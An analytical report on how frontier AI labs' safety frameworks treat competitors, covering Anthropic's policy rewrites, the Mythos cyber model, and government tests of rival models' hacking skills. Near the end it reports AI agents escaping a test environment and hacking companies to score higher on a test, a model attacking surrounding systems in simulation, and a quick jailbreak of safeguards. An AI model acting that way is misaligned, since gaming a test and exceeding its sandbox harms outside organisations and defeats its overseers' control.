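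Comparisons like this are often reasonable. A lab achieves little by blocking information that anyone can get from another chatbot, and marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute (total) risk. European transport regulators also make comparisons, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But their rule holds newcomers to good practice. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor's accidents had killed more people.

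Under marginal reasoning, labs can also create a danger together that none of them counts. If two labs release models that could each enable the same attack, each lab can truthfully say that the attackers could have managed without its model. Meta's February 2025 framework has this problem, at least on paper, because a model reaches its "critical" threshold only if the attack would not occur without "this particular model". Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its asbestos, yet courts in some places would hold all five liable.

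### Anthropic's exceptions, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to have a stricter set of safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.

Under a narrow exception for rivals, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

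In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with the broader clause, which covered rivals who had passed a danger threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. The rival's actions still had to pose a serious risk to the world, but a catastrophe no longer had to be imminent, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

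Both versions put the burden of proof on Anthropic. It had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and it needed evidence about a rival before it could use the exception.

### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop on its own when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

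The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing it, and that the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, could not misuse it. Anthropic itself promised ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behavior and published Risk Reports. These promises are substantial, but Anthropic can keep all of them without meeting the standard it recommends.

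Anthropic gave two somewhat different accounts of why it made the change. In the policy, it attributed the new approach to a collective action problem, meaning that the total risk depends on several developers and no single one can control it. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed three causes:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which weakened the public case for action.
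- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- It could not easily meet the requirements for the most capable models alone.

Only the last of these has much to do with competitors, and part of it does not. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes the strictest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. A slowdown by rivals would not provide that help, so Anthropic would probably have rewritten some of its rules even if every competitor had been willing to pause.

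### The situation that "has not yet arisen"

Jared Kaplan stressed competition more, telling TIME that Anthropic did not think unilateral commitments made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". But Anthropic wrote in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", though it was likely enough to prepare for. The two statements seem to contradict each other.

A claim that rivals are advancing quickly does not contradict the policy, which describes a more specific situation where one developer has paused to put safety measures in place while others continue to train and deploy AI without strong protections. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Rivals can advance quickly without any lab having paused.

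But the policy's remark is also less informative about rivals than it seems. If no lab has paused, the situation it describes has not arisen, whether the other labs' safeguards are excellent or terrible. Kaplan's remark is about how fast rivals are moving, not how good their safeguards are, and a rival that moved fast with strong safeguards would not create the world Anthropic fears.

To show that a pause would backfire, Anthropic would need evidence about the speed and safeguards of the labs that would overtake it. It named no such lab in the policy or the announcement. Its case depends on a forecast of what rivals would do if it stopped. The forecast is plausible, given how hard the labs compete, but Anthropic did not need private evidence to make it and did not claim to have any.

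Anthropic never used the 2024 exception. To lower its safeguards under that clause, it would have had to conclude that another developer had passed a danger threshold or was about to. Rewriting the policy let it relax its commitments without making a claim about any particular developer.

### Three scenarios in Appendix A

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic lists three situations in which its rivals' position would create an obligation. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, which at first meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

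Anthropic has since revised that definition. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also counts if the pace of progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, the combined annual gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two years of gains into one, for an annual gain of about 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic has no obligation to delay until a model meets this high standard.

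| Scenario | Evidence about rivals | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall protection |
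| General upleveling | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and knows that OpenAI is training a new one, but doesn't know how good it is and knows little about how OpenAI would protect it. Anthropic then lacks both clear evidence that it is in the lead and strong evidence that all its competitors are safe, so the appendix does not require it to delay. The result would be the same if Anthropic knew for certain that OpenAI's model was powerful and badly protected.

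This reverses the burden of proof. The 2024 clause kept Anthropic's safeguards in place when it lacked information about rivals, whereas the 2026 appendix leaves it free to continue. Anthropic normally lacks this information because labs keep their best models unreleased. To show that it is in the lead, Anthropic would have to rule out a strong hidden model at every other lab. To show that all its rivals are safe, it would need good information from each of them, and a single secretive or careless lab would be enough to remove the obligation.

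The lead scenario also takes less evidence to leave than to enter. Anthropic has to delay only if there is clear evidence of a lead, but it may resume once it "no longer believe[s]" that the lead is significant. A rumor like the one that reached OpenAI's leaders in 2022 could be enough to change that belief. A company that followed Elon Musk's advice to overestimate competitors would rarely have to delay.

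Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment, so it might treat itself as the leader without clear evidence. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic described the addition as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing.

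The sentence matters as a statement of intent, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had broken it. If the company went ahead with a dangerous model, it could say it had considered a pause and decided against one. The best available check is that Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without changing the three scenarios. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still linked to it around the start of September in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

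### When Anthropic has to analyze its competitors

The policy also requires a "competitive landscape analysis" in some Risk Reports. Anthropic would have to explain what it knows about how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of its main competitors, and how the comparison affected its assessment. It would also have to describe the benefits of continuing and what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

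It owes this analysis only if two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic has determined that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry.
2. It justifies going ahead partly by its low marginal risk.

Anthropic itself decides whether the risk is high. If it rates the risk as low, it can continue without publishing anything about its competitors, even if worries about them strongly influence its decisions.

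The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust's members own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Their approval and the board's help prevent executives from using a rival's recklessness as an excuse. But if marginal risk played only a minor part, Anthropic would still have to analyze its competitors, and the two executives could approve the report alone.

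Readers might not see the analysis even then. Anthropic may redact a public report to meet legal or contractual obligations or to protect confidential business information, public safety or privacy, among other reasons. A lab's information about its rivals could easily qualify on several of these grounds. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason for it. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, so some people outside the leadership could notice if the redacted evidence was weak.

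### Rivals in the 2026 Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has no section comparing Claude with competitors' models. Anthropic's policy did not require one because the company rated the risk as low or very low in all four categories it examined. The exemption depends on those ratings, and METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding on automated research.

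Anthropic did consider marginal risk in that report. For each kind of danger, it set out to assess both the risk its own systems added and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for instance, it judged both to be low, with substantial uncertainty. Giving both assessments is more useful than giving the marginal risk alone, because readers can see whether Anthropic thinks a danger is small or only thinks that others have already caused it.

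In the report, Anthropic is also unusually frank about how it helps its rivals. They may distill its models, obtain its ideas through leaks or work out its methods by studying Claude. Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole field, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more. The company acknowledged that it may be helping others build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, and called this a meaningful caveat to its findings of low risk.

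Anthropic was not sure whether faster progress is bad overall. Acceleration leaves less time to study AI before it becomes dangerous and less time for governments to respond. But Anthropic suggested that acceleration might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian regimes, and might bring very powerful AI while hardware is still scarce, which would limit how suddenly things could change afterward. The point about democracies is a claim about competitors, and Anthropic did not estimate the lead or how much its own work adds to it.

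In the second report, published on August 14, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger internal model but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Two of the four risk ratings got worse but neither went above "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so by its own ratings Anthropic again did not need a competitor analysis.

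Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses the August report. By his account, the chapter on questions that cut across the risks covers acceleration, failures of Anthropic's safety procedures and the benefits of its work. He mentions no comparison with rivals' models there. Anthropic again described how it speeds up other developers, this time including those who use Claude for their own AI research. Mowshowitz added another cause of acceleration, that people push harder when they are behind, and he thought this was having a large effect on OpenAI.

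### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had no clause about competitors in its first Preparedness Framework, which is its name for its safety framework, but added one in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It set itself five conditions:

1. It can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
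2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It stays more protective than the other developer.
5. It shares information to support that last claim.

On paper, OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's at the time, because OpenAI has to confirm something that has already happened, while Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer also limits how far it can loosen its safeguards. But if that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could have very few and still keep its promise.

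Google DeepMind's first safety framework, published in May 2024, did not mention competitors' models. In February 2025 the company wrote that its use of some safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision on security, the protection of a model's weights from theft. Under that provision, the company may adjust its security levels if its model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

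Outsiders can check claims about public models fairly well. The reasoning is also sounder for theft than for most other risks, since a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download. The provision should rarely matter for a frontier model, because the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by several months. But DeepMind did not promise to announce when it used the provision.

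| Framework | What the lab has to establish about rivals | What it may or must then do | If it cannot establish this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe | May loosen restrictions, consulting governments | Restrictions stay |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | May lower safeguards; must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | Safeguards stay |
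| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower safeguards but must stay more protective and say so | Safeguards stay |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models are about as capable and less secure | May lower security | Security stays |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic is clearly in the lead, or all relevant rivals are safe | Must delay as needed | No required delay |

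No lab seems to have publicly used one of these clauses to lower its safeguards, and Williams and colleagues describe no such case. The lack of an announcement is decent evidence that OpenAI has not done so, because it promised to announce any change. It is weaker evidence for Google DeepMind, which could adjust its security without telling anyone.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apparently lets companies compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to secure their own models' weights. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for other safeguards.

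### Three ways to be wrong about a rival

A lab that lowers its safeguards because of a rival has to judge correctly that the rival's model has passed a danger threshold, that it lacks equivalent protections, and that matching it would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues went through these three judgments in order when they criticized the clauses that allow labs to do this. The frameworks do not explain how the labs would make any of these judgments.

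Labs have trouble judging how risky even their own models are. Anthropic wrote in February that Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use them to argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. It added that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A lab that can't settle the question with full access to a model is unlikely to settle it for a competitor's. Rivals could help by testing each other's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

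Protections are even harder to judge from outside. Two labs can use different techniques and get equally good results, so a missing filter does not prove that a model is unsafe. A published safeguard may also not be working. In August, Anthropic revealed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so a competitor relying on its published safeguards could not have known about it and would have thought Anthropic safer than it was. Williams and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake, because a lab that underrates a rival's protections may wrongly lower its own.

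A lab that knew everything about its rival could still be wrong about the total risk. For example, if a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, a second unguarded model makes no difference only when the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more dangerous in combination.

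The number of accidents depends on the number of users. Suppose a safeguard prevents one serious harm a year for every million people who use a chatbot. If a company with 500 million users removes the safeguard, it would cause about 500 more harms a year, whatever its competitors do. The argument that a rival has already created the danger hardly justifies the removal, because the rival is not exposing the company's users to it.

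It works even less well for the risk that AI escapes human control. If each of *n* labs runs a system with an independent 1% chance of such an event, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

Two labs have a combined chance of 1.99%, and ten labs have a combined chance of about 9.6%. Each additional lab adds no more than one percentage point and could call its contribution small, but together the ten labs make the danger almost ten times as large as it would be with one. The true figure could be higher if escaped systems helped each other.

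Safety standards could slip in this way without any lab making an obvious mistake. They could also slip faster, if one careless company led several others to lower their safeguards at once. The least responsible developer would then in effect set the standard for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

The argument for matching a rival is strongest when strict safeguards would drive customers to a more dangerous product. A lab that refused many harmless requests about biology might lose scientists to a competitor with no filters, and the total risk could rise. But Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety may also help a company win customers and recruits and prepare it for future regulation. A lab should therefore show that its safeguards are driving people away before citing that as a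 reason to weaken them.

Williams and colleagues wrote before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, but the first two problems also apply to the new version. If Anthropic overestimates how close its rivals are, it will conclude that it has no clear lead. If it underestimates their safeguards, it will conclude that they are not all safe. Either mistake removes an obligation to delay.

### Anthropic's defense and the replies

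Anthropic argues that a promise it could not keep would have been worse than an honest revision. It could have defined the safeguards for its most capable future models so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also said that the old rules had pushed it to build better filters against biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

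Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it on LessWrong in a personal capacity. He argued that the company had always warned that it might revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for people nonetheless getting the impression that it had firmly promised to pause alone. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

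Karnofsky is right that the earlier versions contained exceptions, but someone who read the 2024 policy could reasonably have expected Anthropic to keep its commitment until it had identified a dangerous rival, at least privately. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. That objection holds even if the new policy is better, because people will trust the next promise less.

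Thezvi accepts that a lab must sometimes relax its rules when it learns more, but in his later review he complains that companies do it too easily, especially when a particular model is about to cross a line. The point of an if-then commitment is to decide before there is a product to release and a reason to want a different answer. Thezvi also credits Anthropic for its Risk Reports. He was skeptical of them at first but said he had been wrong, because the company disclosed embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet.

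The deeper disagreement is about what Anthropic can do only by staying at the frontier. The company says its position lets it make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, study the most capable models and speak to governments with authority. It wrote in February that it would not preserve that position "at all costs", but didn't say when it would give it up. Thezvi sees some merit in the case but notes that Anthropic can't be objective about whether its own work passes a cost-benefit test.

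Anthropic's admission that it speeds up its rivals also complicates its argument against pausing. If Anthropic paused, its rivals would lose some of the pressure to keep up and some of the ideas they now get from it. Chinese labs would have no newer Claude to distill, and the more they depend on copying, as Anthropic says they do, the more a pause would slow them. But they could still copy models from OpenAI and Google, which don't need Claude to make progress. If Anthropic paused alone, it might therefore lose its lead and gain the world only a little time. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much time a pause would gain.

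## Claude Mythos and the forecast of when rivals would catch up

Six weeks after rewriting its safety policy, Anthropic made a forecast about its rivals that outsiders could test. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said other AI companies would release comparable models in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

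Graham forecast that rivals would catch up between October 2026 and October 2027. OpenAI almost certainly caught up before October 2026. Whether Chinese developers did too depends on what counts as "similar".

### A limited release with a deadline

Anthropic's program for defenders, *Project Glasswing* (2026), included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation as partners. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

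For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description of the flaw, a short code that anyone can compute from the text but that doesn't reveal what the text says. Once a patch is out, Anthropic can publish the description, and outsiders can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had written the description by April 7.

The forecast about rivals helped justify both limiting the release and urging defenders to hurry. Defenders benefit from a head start only if no other company releases an equally capable model right away, and they need to rush only if some company eventually will. A forecast of three weeks would have made the restriction look nearly pointless, and one of ten years would have removed the urgency.

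Anthropic would probably have limited the release even without rivals, because it had not yet developed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a weaker Claude Opus model first. The urgency depended much more on the forecast. Anthropic wrote that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to less careful developers, and that defenders had to act at once.

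### Where the months came from

Anthropic gave no number of months in its announcement and cited only "the rate of AI progress". Graham gave the number in his interview, and Axios reported no calculation behind it.

Anthropic gave a reason to expect that rivals would eventually catch up, though that reason doesn't help predict when. ARI, a policy group in Washington, reports that Anthropic's chief science officer attributed Mythos's hacking skills to general improvement, not special training. If so, other labs that were making their models better at programming would get the same skills without trying to.

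Outsiders' estimates were close to the bottom of Graham's range. CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, relayed reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cited an estimate of seven months for Chinese models. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, expected open-weight models to catch up in about six months. Graham could have based his range on public estimates like these, with some margin for error, and without any private evidence about a competitor.

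Press reports also suggested that six months was too long. The Axios article with Graham's forecast noted that OpenAI and others were already working on similar models. A day later, Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was finalizing one. On April 10, Fortune (2026) wrote that an OpenAI model with the internal name "Spud" could reportedly match Mythos. Anthropic's public forecast was less accurate than what reporters were hearing that week, whatever the company knew about OpenAI.

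Anthropic's later forecasts covered fewer rivals. On May 5, Dario Amodei said companies had 6 to 12 months to fix their software before Chinese models equaled Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. eWeek's *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks* later reported that Anthropic put itself 6 to 18 months ahead of open-source models. Graham had given the same range for all other AI companies. The journalist may have paraphrased loosely, and it is reasonable to worry about open-weight models because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But Graham's broader forecast was already in doubt by May.

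### OpenAI's 23 days

The main independent tester was AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. It ran Mythos on "The Last Ones", the same 32-step simulated attack that it later used to test Kimi K3. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It did not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

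AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the end of the month. ypyl (2026), in *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities*, reports that the model solved 71.4% of the expert-level puzzles and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Willison (2026) noted on April 30 that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already available to everyone. By this measure, OpenAI needed at most 23 days to catch up, not six months.

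Two weeks later, in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* made the comparison less clear. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 now finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the models on The Last Ones. If they were equally good, Mythos would get six or more of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time.

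Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack), and found a larger difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5. An early version of Mythos was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Glasswing's partners received was much better. Epoch estimated that this version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (range 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (range 1 to 5), though the ranges overlap. Some earlier comparisons had missed the difference because both models scored near the maximum.

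Even if GPT-5.5 doesn't count as similar to Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra almost certainly does, and it came out on September 3, 149 days after the forecast. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had beaten its hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI has not yet tested other labs' frontier models on it, so the comparison with Mythos is indirect.

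*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, also found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not break into fully hardened targets. On Irregular's individual challenges, Astra averaged 100% in attacking networks, up from 94% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% in evading detection.

Google's interval is harder to establish. Epoch lists a score of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro on a set of complete attacks, where Mythos Preview later succeeded in 29.2% of runs. But Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the score only shows where Google stood before the forecast. UK AISI and CAISI report that four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones by July 2026. Their text doesn't name the models, one of which may have been Google's.

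### The Chinese models

The first reports of a Chinese model equal to Mythos appeared within three months. On June 30, Mallett (2026) wrote in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* that a new Chinese model rivaled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities. But spotting vulnerabilities is only part of an attack, and AISI's results for the best open-weight models of the time were much weaker.

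In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, a longer test. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled there because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells proprietary models, took the result on The Last Ones as a sign that open models generalize less well than proprietary ones (*Import AI 465*, 2026).

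Adding the lag of 4 to 7 months to April 7 gives a window from early August to early November 2026. AISI warned against extrapolating this way because the lag was estimated from models that had caught up with the February frontier, before Mythos and GPT-5.5 jumped ahead.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 100 days after the forecast. K3 finished The Last Ones once, so Moonshot had caught up if "similar" means being able to finish it at all. But K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos in April, and it trailed the best American models at attacking Chrome.

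Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by September 30, Anthropic had concluded that the model had "Mythos-class" hacking abilities and weak safeguards. That was 176 days after Graham's forecast, a week short of six months, and more than a month before Amodei's window for Chinese models opened. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has long warned about Chinese AI, so it had an interest in calling the model dangerous. But it was also admitting that a rival had caught up sooner than Amodei, its chief executive, had predicted.

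Irregular's results for GLM-5.3 were more modest. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it still trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Because it never completed the other 10, its average success rate can't be higher than 23%. That would put it below Mythos Preview's 29.2% if the two sets of attacks were equally hard, which is uncertain.

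### How the definition changes the answer

| What counts as "similar" | First rival to qualify | Date in 2026 | Time since April 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes The Last Ones at least once | GPT-5.5 | By April 30 | At most 23 days |
| Spots flaws about as well, according to the press | A Chinese model | By June 30 | At most 84 days |
| Chinese model that finishes The Last Ones at least once | Kimi K3 | July 16 | 100 days |
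| Matches or beats the version Glasswing's partners received | GPT-6 Astra, almost certainly | September 3 | 149 days |
| Chinese model with "Mythos-class" hacking, in Anthropic's judgment | GLM-5.3 | By September 30 | At most 176 days |

Every rival in the table caught up less than six months (183 days) after April 7, which was earlier than forecast. For OpenAI, the forecast was wrong under any reasonable definition of catching up. For Chinese developers, it could still hold under a stricter definition. If a Chinese model has to complete attacks as reliably as Mythos Preview in independent tests, GLM-5.3 may not qualify, in which case no Chinese model had caught up by the end of October.

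The risk to defenders also depends on whether attackers can use the model. AISI switched off Astra's cyber safeguards for its tests, but the public version has them on. The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers needed only six hours to develop a jailbreak that got around GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. Users can remove such safeguards from open-weight models. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. A weaker model without safeguards may therefore be more useful to criminals than a stronger one that refuses to help.

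### Was it marketing?

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a commentator who accused the company of planting seeds in "the hype garden", though Marcus praised Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for having the most powerful model. It also planned to charge Glasswing's participants for Mythos once their credits ran out.

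The skeptics had some good evidence about finding software flaws. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that Mythos was better than earlier AI tools. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

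Epoch found that 21 notable organizations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The increase could reflect a better model or a sudden rise in spending on the search by Anthropic and its partners. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantages at this task were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

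The charge of hype is much weaker for exploit development. AISI, which had no product to sell, found a clear jump over earlier models, and Epoch reached the same conclusion from tests by several organizations. AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company.

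The skeptics' evidence also makes Anthropic's forecast look worse. If small open models could already find many of the same flaws, part of the ability Anthropic was warning about had spread before the announcement. Anthropic overstated its lead, which made the company look good, but a shorter forecast would have given people more reason to patch quickly. The mistake therefore looks more like overconfidence than an attempt to frighten people.

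GPT-5.5's arrival doesn't seem to have changed Anthropic's policy much. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted and expanded Glasswing. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. On October 6, a day short of six months after the forecast, it announced three tiers of access for security professionals. Despite the restriction, at least one group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security.

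### Why outsiders could check this one

Unlike Elon Musk when he predicted OpenAI's irrelevance, Graham gave a number of months and tied it to what a model could do, so a rival's release could prove him wrong. AISI had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023 and could test Anthropic's model and its competitors' on the same simulated attack, so people could check the forecast without seeing what Anthropic knew about OpenAI.

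The Chinese result is still open to argument because Graham didn't define "similar". He could have said that before October no rival would release a model able to finish The Last Ones in at least 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts would still have been too few for a fair test, because GPT-5.5 would have missed that threshold in AISI's first report and met it two weeks later.

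## Slowing down only if others do: claims about unreleased models in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the labs' strongest models were unreleased, which made claims about them harder to check than Graham's forecast. The labs had also begun to argue about whether any of them could slow down, and the main claim about competitors was that they would overtake a lab that slowed down alone.

### OpenAI delays Astra

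On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies while trying to score higher on a hacking test. One was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Astra soon caused a second delay, though it was not involved in the breach. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

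OpenAI gave more detail on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), and two days later it released Astra, limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers.

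The evidence OpenAI published for these decisions was about its own models and did not depend on claims about competitors. OpenAI delayed Astra because of the model's capabilities. Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws, and during a newer version of the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a simulation OpenAI built based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

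### What Anthropic disclosed about Model 2

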